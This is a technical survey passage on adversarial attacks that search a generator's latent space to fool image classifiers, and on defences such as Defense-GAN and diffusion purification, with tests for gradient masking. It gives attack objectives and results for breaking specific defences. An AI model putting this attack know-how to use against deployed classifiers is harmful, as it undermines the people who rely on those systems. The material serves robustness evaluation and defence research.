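$$-\log f\big(y_t \mid D(z,y)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\,|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c\big(y \mid D(z,y)\big).$$

The objective rewards the wrong answer $y_t$, penalises distance between $z$ and its random start $z^0$, and rewards pictures that a separate classifier $c$ still classifies as $y$. Without the latent penalty, the search might find the same picture every time. Five paid workers then labelled each resulting picture.

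| Classifier attacked | Pixel attack succeeds | Decoder-search images that people accept as $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |
| MNIST, certified (Kolter and Wong) | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |

The certificate remains valid because it covers only small pixel changes to existing images, whereas the search creates new ones. The two columns also measure different things. For the certified model, the 88.8% in the right-hand column is the share of images that people judged to show the intended digit, among those that had already fooled the classifier. It excludes any searches that found no misclassified image, which would be the ones to examine for a failing gradient. The share also varied by digit and was only 57.3% for images intended as 1s.

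A pixel attack on another certified classifier needed perturbations of up to 0.31 per pixel to match this success rate. People distinguished the resulting images from real digits 92.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for images from the decoder search (guessing would give 50%). The decoder's images therefore looked more natural, but people could still usually tell they were synthetic.

However, a fixed generator limits the attacker. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found that ordinary adversarial training quickly defends against this search, because the classifier learns to correctly classify the images the generator can produce. The same training failed against a generator that the attacker had trained to fool the classifier, so resistance to one generator is weak evidence of resistance to others.

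### Tampering with the code in transit

The attacker whom Kos and colleagues imagined could not alter the latent vector on its way to the receiver. Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, assume an attacker who can. This attacker intercepts the code of a face and adds a fixed vector $\Delta z$, so that the receiver sees the same person with a smile added. Subtracting the vector removes a smile. To learn it, they minimise

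$$\ell\big(C(D(z + \Delta z)),\, 1 - y\big) + \lVert \Delta z \rVert_p,$$

where $C$ classifies the decoded face as smiling or not and $y$ is its true label. One vector works for almost all faces, which they attribute to the nearly linear structure of the VAE's latent space. An attacker with this access could also replace the whole code with that of another picture. The fixed vector has the advantage of preserving the rest of the face, and the attacker can compute it in advance.

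The classifier was more confident about the tampered faces than about reconstructions of real examples of the same class. With a VAE that had learned nothing about smiles, its average confidence was 0.98 for added smiles and 0.79 for reconstructions of real ones. A receiver who monitored these scores could notice the difference.

Creswell and colleagues say that the attack doesn't require the VAE's parameters, only its codes and a classifier's output. This is true once the vector has been learned, but learning it is harder. The loss depends on the decoded image, so its gradient passes through the classifier and the decoder. An attacker without their weights would have to estimate that gradient from many queries or learn the vector on a substitute model.

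Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, tried to ruin the decoded picture rather than change its meaning. They ran ten steps of projected gradient descent on the latent vectors of small VAEs. These vectors had 10 coordinates for MNIST, 30 for Fashion-MNIST and 128 for CelebA. The untargeted attack degraded the reconstructions on all three datasets. When the target was an all-black picture, a perturbation budget of 1 was enough to make MNIST digits almost disappear.

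They attribute this to holes in the latent space, where the decoder saw too little training data, and to regions where the prior has low density.

It is less certain that the latent changes were small. Lu and Chen define the budget as a Euclidean distance, but their update moves each coordinate by the sign of its gradient and then clips the result. If the clipping also works coordinate by coordinate, a budget of 1 allows a shift of length $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, on MNIST, which is as long as a typical draw from the prior.

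The attack also used a coarse step size of 1. With such clipping and a budget of 0.5 or less, each step would move every coordinate with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range. The attack could then miss a more damaging latent vector between the extremes, which smaller steps might find within the same budget.

Deterministic autoencoders did slightly better than VAEs in these tests. The difference was largest on MNIST and almost disappeared on CelebA. The comparison is fair only if both latent spaces have the same scale, which their shared training penalty encourages but does not ensure. Adversarial training of the decoder helped against small latent changes but not against changes much larger than those used in training.

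### The Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar and colleagues use the decoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5 to attack classifiers whose weights they do not use. They compute the gradient on one classifier, the surrogate, and hope the resulting image also fools others. Their Latent Transfer Attack encodes a photograph at 256 × 256 pixels, then adjusts its latent vector over 150 steps to increase the surrogate's classification loss. A soft penalty discourages pixel changes beyond a nominal budget of 16/255.

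Two additions make the search less dependent on details of the surrogate. At each step, the program resizes and crops the decoded picture in four random ways and averages the loss over them. Classifiers usually accept pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, so a perturbation that worked only at the decoder's resolution might not survive resizing. Every ten steps, the program also blurs the latent change with a small Gaussian filter $G$:

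$$z \leftarrow z_0 + G * (z - z_0).$$

This suppresses local artefacts that accumulate during the search.

The table compares the attack with the strongest pixel attack for each surrogate. Success is the average over nine classifiers, including the surrogate when it is one of them. The size of the change is the root mean square per pixel value in units of 1/255, converted from the signal-to-noise ratios that Shaar and colleagues report.

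| Surrogate | Latent Transfer Attack: success / change | Strongest pixel attack: success / change |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% / 19.7 | 83.4% / 11.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% / 20.3 | 90.6% / 11.9 |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% / 29.4 | 79.3% / 14.5 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the latent attack's advantage was mainly on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It fooled one of them, ViT-B/16, in 71.3% of cases, compared with 49.5% for the best pixel attack. The pixel attack P2FA did better on several convolutional networks, which are more similar to the surrogate. Against defences such as purification with a diffusion model, the latent attack led by 20 to 34 percentage points on average.

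These comparisons are not at an equal budget. A hard limit of 16/255 would keep the root mean square perturbation at or below 16 steps, and the latent attack exceeds that with every surrogate. The penalty is too weak to prevent this. Even with a weight of 10, it would add only 0.39 to the loss if every pixel value overshot the budget by 10/255. Cutting the probability of the correct label by a third would be enough to offset that. Accordingly, the success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% when the nominal budget was changed from 4/255 to 32/255.

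Some of the excess is harmless to the classifier. Encoding and decoding a photograph without an attack changes it by 12.8 steps but causes errors in only 10.2% of cases. If this reconstruction error is independent of the change from the search, the search adds about 15 steps with ResNet-50, still more than the pixel attack's 11.5.

Removing components shows how much the latent search achieves without them (ResNet-50 is the surrogate):

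| Version tested by Shaar and colleagues | Success | Change in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 12.8 |
| Latent search only | 96.8% | 25.9 |
| Latent search, pixel penalty | 96.5% | 24.8 |
| Latent search, random transformations | 98.1% | 27.6 |
| Latent search, smoothing | 82.0% | 18.1 |
| Latent search, transformations and smoothing | 90.3% | 20.1 |
| Complete attack | 89.9% | 19.7 |

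The latent search alone succeeds more often than the complete attack, though it changes the image more. Adding smoothing to the search lowers success by 14.8 points, but smoothing is the only component that makes the change much smaller. Shaar and colleagues call the random transformations the main driver of transfer, but adding them gains only 1.3 points without smoothing and 8.3 points with it.

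The ablation therefore separates the latent search from the other components, but not from the larger perturbations it produces. Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to the decoder's tendency to produce smooth, low-frequency changes, which may fool many different classifiers and are hard for purifiers to remove. Their frequency measurements show that the perturbations are smoother than those of the pixel attacks, which supports the first half of this explanation. But larger perturbations also tend to transfer better. Running the pixel attacks at about 20 steps, with and without a filter that removes high frequencies, would show how much the latent space contributes.

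The changes were also noticeable. Eight participants judged 19% of the altered pictures to be originals, about the same as for one of the pixel attacks, compared with 91.5% of the clean pictures. The attack took 38 seconds per picture, while the pixel attacks took between 0.5 and 23 seconds.

### Where the search gets stuck

A constructed decoder with one latent number and one pixel shows how rectifier units can stop a search. It has three hidden units and a rectifier at the output:

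$$a = \max(0, z-1), \quad b = \max(0, -z), \quad c = \max(0, -z-0.5),$$
$$D(z) = \max(0,\; 2a + b - 2c).$$

The attacker wants a white pixel, $D(z) = 1$, and minimises $(D(z)-1)^2$ by gradient descent with small steps. The solution is $z = 1.5$, where $a = 0.5$ and the other hidden units are off.

| Start $z$ | Pixel | Loss | Derivative of the loss | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | stays, output unit off |
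| −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.49 | −1.4 | moves right, stops near −0.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.4 | moves left, stops near −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | stays, all hidden units off |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 | −2.4 | reaches 1.5, loss 0 |

At $z = 0.5$, there is a solution one unit away but no gradient pointing to it. The gradient is less likely to vanish completely in a wide network, because every path from the latent vector to the loss would have to contain an inactive unit. More often, it vanishes along only some latent directions.

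The kink at $z = -0.5$ causes a different failure. The derivative is −1 just to its left and +1 just to its right, so the search goes back and forth around a local minimum with a loss of 0.25. An evaluator who looked only for vanishing gradients would miss it. In a larger decoder, each pattern of active and inactive units defines a region where the decoder is linear. The gradient is exact inside the region, but a step that crosses the boundary may continue in a direction that no longer reduces the loss.

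Random restarts are a simple remedy. Only starts above 1 succeed here, and a standard normal draw lands there about 16% of the time. Ten independent starts would therefore find the solution 82% of the time.

Leaky rectifiers, which have a small slope for negative inputs, solve part of the problem. If every unit in the example had a slope of 0.1 when off, the derivative at $z = 0.5$ would be −0.57 and would lead the search to a solution near 1.38, but the false minimum at −0.5 would remain.

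If a decoder ends in a sigmoid or tanh, its pixels can also saturate and stop responding to the latent vector, as in the earlier scalar example. Cross-entropy on the pixel restored the gradient there, but an attacker can use it only when aiming for a particular picture. When a classifier supplies the loss, its gradient has no factor that cancels the small slope of an almost completely black or white pixel, so the search has to rely on the pixels in between, such as those at the edges of a pen stroke.

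A search can fail even with a perfect gradient. Draws from a standard normal prior in 64 dimensions have a length of about 8, so the decoder is trained on almost no vectors of length 20. If the search moves that far out, the classifier may misclassify an image that people can't recognise either. Penalties on latent distance and an auxiliary classifier make this less likely, but the auxiliary classifier can also be fooled, so people still need to check the images.

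### Theorems on inverting ReLU generators

The simplest decoder search is inversion: given a picture $x$, find a latent vector $z$ such that $D(z) = x$. Defenders who place a generator in front of a classifier also face this problem. If the generator produced $x$, a solution exists, so the search can fail only because of the algorithm.

Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) observe in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that, with a single layer of rectifiers, every positive pixel of an image $x$ gives a linear equation, $w_i^\top z + b_i = x_i$, and every zero pixel gives an inequality, $w_i^\top z + b_i \le 0$. A linear program can therefore find a $z$ that produces $x$ in polynomial time.

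With more layers, the program has only the final output and must work out which hidden units were on. Given that on-off pattern, it would again have a linear system to solve, but 20 hidden units allow up to about a million patterns. Lei and colleagues prove that deciding whether any solution exists is NP-complete for a two-layer network whose latent coordinates are all 1 or −1, and for a four-layer network with real coordinates. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such case in polynomial time. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) proves a stronger result, that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of latent coordinates, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems.

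These are worst cases, and random networks are much easier. Lei and colleagues assume independent Gaussian weights and layers that each have at least 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs. About half the units in such a layer are on, so a layer with $k$ inputs typically gives about $1.05k$ equations, enough to determine all $k$ unknowns. The program can then recover the exact latent vector with high probability by solving one layer at a time, starting at the output. Noise in the picture makes this harder because each layer multiplies the error bound by a constant.

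That method avoids gradient descent altogether. Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, show when the gradient itself is trustworthy. They study the squared error

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert D(z) - D(z_0) \rVert^2$$

and a version in which the searcher has only random linear measurements of the picture. With high probability, the error decreases in some direction from every point outside two small neighbourhoods, one around the true vector $z_0$ and one around a negative multiple of it. At $z = 0$, every direction leads downhill. One-sided derivatives deal with the kinks, and the formula for the direction also works there.

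The theorem requires a fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights and no bias terms. Each layer must be wider than the one before by a factor that grows with the logarithm of its width. These assumptions exclude the constructed decoder, which has only three hidden units and uses biases to create its flat stretch. Even when they hold, a search may stall near the negative multiple, but the searcher can then try the opposite vector. Hand and Voroninski describe the shape of the error surface but do not prove that a particular algorithm converges. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) reports such a proof for a later subgradient method.

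We cannot tell from either kind of theorem whether an attack on a real classifier will succeed. The favourable results do not carry over to trained decoders, because training gives the weights structure that independent random weights lack. The hardness results do not rule out an attack, because an attacker does not need to reproduce a particular picture exactly. The attacker only needs a latent vector that decodes to a picture the classifier gets wrong, and there may be many.

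Inversion is still a useful test of the optimiser. An evaluator can decode a known latent vector and check whether the search recovers the picture from a different starting point. If the search often fails this test, its failure to find adversarial images is poor evidence of robustness. Passing is less conclusive, because the classifier can still weaken the gradient during an attack.

A search without gradients covers that case. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves a population of latent vectors to produce images that fool the classifier. If such a search finds errors that gradient descent on the same generator missed, that is a common sign of gradient masking.

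## Generators placed in front of a classifier as a defence

A generator trained on clean handwritten digits can draw digits but, ideally, not the faint pattern an attacker adds to them. A defender can therefore replace each incoming picture with the closest one the generator can draw, and classify that instead. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) does this with any classifier and assumes no particular attack. Here the defender runs the decoder search, so an attacker who wants a gradient with respect to the pixels has to get it through that search.

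### The search inside Defense-GAN

For each picture $x$, the program draws 10 random latent vectors and runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each, looking for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert D(z) - x \rVert^2.$$

It keeps the latent vector with the smallest error and classifies $D(z^*)$.

The defended classifier's accuracy depends on both the number of search steps and the number of starts. With 100 steps from a single start, it got only 70% of clean MNIST digits right, because the search often ended in a poor local minimum. With ten starts it got 98%. On altered digits, accuracy rose from 80% at 25 steps to 93% at 400, then fell to 91% at 1,600, because a long search begins to reproduce the perturbation too.

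A white-box attack that took a single step along the gradient's sign cut one MNIST classifier's accuracy to 22% without the defence, but only to 99% with it. Samangouei and colleagues credit the loop of gradient steps, which an attacker has to unroll in order to differentiate it. However, their own results contain a warning sign of gradient masking. They also made altered pictures on substitute networks, which an attacker can train just by querying the target, and these pictures did more damage:

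| Accuracy of classifier A with Defense-GAN, budget 0.3 | Pictures made on a substitute | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91% to 93% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 48% to 59% | 88% |

Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under a white-box attack is at most 48%, because a white-box attacker could have used the images crafted against the substitute model. At this perturbation budget, people also struggle to recognise the clothes. Revealing the random starting points to the attacker changed little, although it should help anyone whose gradient works.

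### Backpropagation through the loop

Each step of the search computes $z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta \nabla_z \lVert D(z_k) - x \rVert^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Differentiating this with respect to the picture gives

$$\frac{dz_{k+1}}{dx} = (I - \eta H_k)\,\frac{dz_k}{dx} + 2\eta\, J_D(z_k)^\top,$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to $z$. The picture influences every step, and each influence then passes through the factor $I - \eta H$ of all the steps that follow. If these factors stretch some direction by 1.05 each time, 200 of them stretch it about 17,000-fold. This can happen where the error surface curves downwards or where the steps are too long. If they shrink it by 0.95 each time, less than 1/28,000 is left.

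Shrinking alone would not stop an attacker, because in a search that converges, the early steps no longer matter and the derivative settles at $2H^{-1}J_D^\top$, which the attacker could use. But a search that stops after 200 steps may not have converged. The choice among ten starts is another obstacle, because a tiny change to the picture can cause a different start to be selected, and the output then jumps in a way the derivative does not predict.

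### Obfuscated gradients and their substitutes

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that a defence causes by design, and they distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary with random choices the defence makes at test time, so a single draw gives a poor estimate. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation such as the loop above.

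For shattered gradients, an attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces the troublesome step with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence returns nearly the same picture it received, the identity function is often a good enough approximation, and BPDA is then the straight-through estimator. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well worked far worse, because the attacker was then optimising against a different model. For stochastic gradients, the attacker can use Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws.

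"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks completely broke six of those. The table gives three examples, all with a perturbation budget of 0.031. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Defence broken by Athalye and colleagues | Remedy | Accuracy, earlier attack → new attack |
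|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of on-off values (CIFAR-10) | BPDA with a smooth version of the encoding | 50% → 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | EOT | 33% → 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards a more probable one (CIFAR-10) | BPDA with the identity | 46% → 9% |

Defense-GAN was the seventh defence. Samangouei and colleagues had also tried an iterative attack with no limit on the perturbation, and it fooled their strongest model on fewer than 5% of pictures. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling the loop had made the gradient unusable.

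They first avoided the loop by searching for a latent code $z$ that minimised $\lVert D(z)-x \rVert^2 + c\,\ell(f(D(z)))$, where $\ell$ is small when the classifier is wrong. This found misclassified pictures for every digit, with perturbations only about 1.5 times as large as those needed on an undefended classifier. Defense-GAN would return these pictures unchanged if its own search were perfect, so they would defeat an ideal version. They didn't defeat the real one because its imperfect search moved them slightly, which often restored the right label.

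BPDA with the identity did better against the real defence, but still left accuracy at 55%. Athalye and colleagues report distortion as the Euclidean length divided by the 784 pixels. The largest distortion among the successful attacks was 0.0051, which corresponds to a length of 4.0, or a root mean square of 0.14 per pixel. That is nearly three times what an undefended classifier needed on average.

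The identity is a poor substitute for the derivative of $D(z^*)$ with respect to $x$. Near a minimum that fits the image well, this derivative is approximately $J_D(J_D^\top J_D)^{-1}J_D^\top$. This matrix keeps only changes that the generator can produce, in at most as many directions as there are latent coordinates, whereas the identity keeps all 784. An attacker who relies on the identity therefore uses much of the budget on changes that the search removes.

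### Pairs of latent vectors

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, settled whether the remaining 55% was real. They start from a more powerful attacker who chooses both pictures:

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; \ell\big(f(D(z)),\, f(D(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert D(z) - D(z') \rVert \le 2\eta + \epsilon.$$

Here $\ell$ measures the distance between the classifier's two outputs, and $\eta$ is now the greatest distance allowed between an input and its reconstruction. If a real picture and its altered copy are $\epsilon$ apart, and each lies within $\eta$ of its reconstruction, the reconstructions are at most $2\eta + \epsilon$ apart. The maximum therefore covers every successful attack, even one that relies on a bad result from the inner search, but it can also be large because of a pair that resembles no real picture.

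To attack Defense-GAN, Jalal and colleagues fix a test digit $x$ and search for one latent vector whose decoded picture stays within a distortion of 0.0051 from $x$. They add random noise of a fixed length to the picture and average the loss over 100 draws of the noise. The noise imitates the errors of the defender's search, so the optimiser must find a picture that stays misclassified after the search moves it.

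This reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% in the version Athalye and colleagues had run, which used 20,000 search steps instead of 200. With the original settings, accuracy fell to 5% after Jalal and colleagues had tried several noise lengths for each digit. Trying several versions of a digit against a random defence gives some extra successes by luck, but hardly enough to explain a fall from 55%, so most of the apparent robustness had come from a poor gradient.

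They also used the pairs for training. An MNIST classifier with ordinary adversarial training got 89.9% of digits right under perturbations of Euclidean length 1.5. Adding occasional training steps on the pairs raised this to 96.3%. At length 2.5, longer than any perturbation used in training, the first classifier fell to 76.1% but the second only to 95.2%. Such a small drop could mean unusual robustness or a masked gradient. The reported tests all use projected gradient descent, so a gradient-free or transferred attack would be a necessary check.

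### Purification with a diffusion model

Diffusion-based purification, which forgers use on protected photographs, can also defend a classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds moderate noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result. The noise should mask the perturbation while leaving enough of the picture for the model to restore it.

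Every denoising step in DiffPure has a derivative, and there is no inner search, but the number of steps makes the gradient hard to compute. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, and Yang and colleagues report that just five steps on 256 × 256 images took up to 25 GB of memory. The gradient can also vanish or explode, as in Defense-GAN's loop, and fresh noise at each step changes it from run to run.

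Evaluators have avoided the memory problem in several ways. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards. It needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead compute the gradient through a surrogate process with fewer, longer denoising steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) backpropagates through one segment of the chain at a time and adds a loss at intermediate steps so that the gradient has shorter paths to the input.

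*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses checkpointing, which stores only the image between steps and recomputes each step during the backward pass. The gradient is exact and memory use stays constant, but the attack takes about twice as long.

The table shows how estimates of DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed, all with a budget of 8/255.

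| Evaluation | Gradient and attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers, 2022 | adjoint method, AutoAttack | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | BPDA | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | surrogate process, AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | surrogate process, projected gradient descent with EOT | 46.8% |
| *DiffAttack*, 2023 | segments, added loss | 46.9% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | *DiffAttack*, rescored over 50 purifications | 61.6% |
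| Du and colleagues, 2026 | exact gradient with EOT | 42.8% |

BPDA made the defence look strongest. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to the identity function being a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier, which noticeably changes even clean pictures. BPDA works well against JPEG compression and blurring, which change pictures much less.

An attack using an approximate gradient had already produced most of the drop in 2023. Du and colleagues used 510 pictures and Lee and Kim used 512, so the four-point difference between their results is within sampling error. Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% accuracy at almost the same budget for the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues. Although the test pictures and attacks differ, DiffPure shows no clear advantage over that older method.

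Exact gradients mattered far more for another purifier, which takes 1,500 random steps, each guided by the gradient of an energy function. This function is a network trained to give realistic pictures low values. The procedure resembles the Monte Carlo correction of VAE latents but works on pixels. On a version with smooth activation functions, an attack using BPDA left accuracy at 49.8%, while one using the exact gradient reduced it to 6.1%.

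The smooth activations were probably essential. Differentiating one of these steps requires the second derivatives of the energy network, which are zero almost everywhere if the network uses rectifier units. The exact Jacobian of each step is then the identity, as BPDA assumes. The network's slope changes only at the kinks, and neither gradient includes those changes. Du and colleagues leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work, so the original version still has no result comparable to the 6.1%.

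### Robust or only random?

Averaging over random draws makes an attack much stronger. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a 20-step attack left DiffPure at 69.0% accuracy with one draw per step and 56.0% with ten. The paper also tests two purifiers against an attacker who knows the exact noise they will use, and both lose most of their robustness. It concludes that purification removes perturbations poorly and that randomness provides most of the protection.

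The noise still gives some protection. An attacker who doesn't know it needs a picture that is misclassified for most draws, and such pictures may be rarer than ones that work for a single known draw. The protection depends on keeping the noise secret and on how many attempts the attacker gets. If an altered picture is misclassified in 10% of draws, submitting it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

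Averaging can also mislead the attacker. Suppose a pixel must get brighter to cause an error on half of the draws and darker on the other half. The average gradient is close to zero, yet an attacker who commits to either direction succeeds half the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a gradient dilemma and attacks the vulnerable draws selectively. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) also points to inaccurate gradients and tests with a single purification, and argues that diffusion purification collapses once evaluators allow resubmission.

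The opposite error is to record a success as soon as one purification fails during the attack. Du and colleagues warn against this, since a single failure may be luck. When they rescored the saved pictures from *DiffAttack*, accuracy was 55.5% with one fresh purification and 61.6% with a verdict averaged over 50. Results from single purifications also vary between trials. Three trials of their own attack on the same 60 pictures gave 48%, 57% and 58%.

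*TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak's low-frequency attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, the lowest figure of all. The attack aims for perceptual similarity and doesn't limit the change to individual pixels, so the result can't be added to the table above. It does show that smooth changes survive denoising, much as they did in the Latent Transfer Attack. *TARO* also proposes a purifier that held up substantially better against the same attack.

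Evaluation methods still differ widely between new defences. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients, with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. *NADD* (2026) uses the surrogate process because full gradients take a lot of computation. *PurSAMERE* (2026) gives the attacker the purifier's random seed, so randomness no longer hinders the attack, but it relies on BPDA for the gradient. Given the DiffPure results, a high score against BPDA is weak evidence of robustness for any purifier that is far from the identity function.

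The compute required is an obstacle, even for small tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) needed two high-end graphics cards for two days to attack a purifier with only nine denoising steps. The attack left 14.1% of 64 pictures correctly classified in the worst case, though the purifier's randomness can also cause errors without an attack.

### Tests for gradient masking

*An attack with a large enough budget must succeed.* With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, whatever its original value. All inputs are then identical, so no classifier can do better than always naming the most common class, which gives 10% accuracy for ten equally common classes. If accuracy stays above that level, the attack has failed.

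*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies this test to purifiers for AI agents that read screenshots of web shops. At 128/255, two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. If the attacker is allowed to alter the whole page and guessing would be less accurate than that, the attack was not optimal, even though its gradient was exact.

A steady fall in accuracy as the perturbation budget grows proves little about robustness at small budgets. When Samangouei and colleagues raised the budget from 0.1 to 0.3, Defense-GAN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell steadily from 88% to 51%. But they used a one-step attack on a substitute network, and even random noise would eventually produce a similar decline.

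*An iterative attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a single-step attack.* The comparison is valid only if both attacks use the same budget and norm, and they should also use the same number of random draws. If the iterative attack does worse, it has probably become stuck. But both attacks use the same gradient, so a consistently misleading one can weaken both without changing which is stronger. An iterative attack can also outperform a single step while still well short of its full strength. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points.

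*Attacks that don't use the model's gradient should not beat white-box attacks.* Defense-GAN failed this test in its first publication. The size of the gap depends on the substitute model used for the attack, and a poor substitute may not expose the problem. Gradient-free attacks can also miss it, because they need many queries and a random defence gives noisy outputs. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, yet it left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, while projected gradient descent with EOT lowered accuracy to 46.8%. An evaluator who checked only that AutoAttack's gradient-free part did no better than the rest would have missed this gap of 17 points.

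The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of defences. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) finds that adversarially trained classifiers do better under projected gradient descent with EOT, while purifiers do better under AutoAttack. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. If the defence is random, each success then needs to be checked on new random draws. Otherwise, if a purifier misclassifies certain pictures in 5% of draws without any attack, it would appear to fail on 64% of those pictures after 20 attacks that have no effect.
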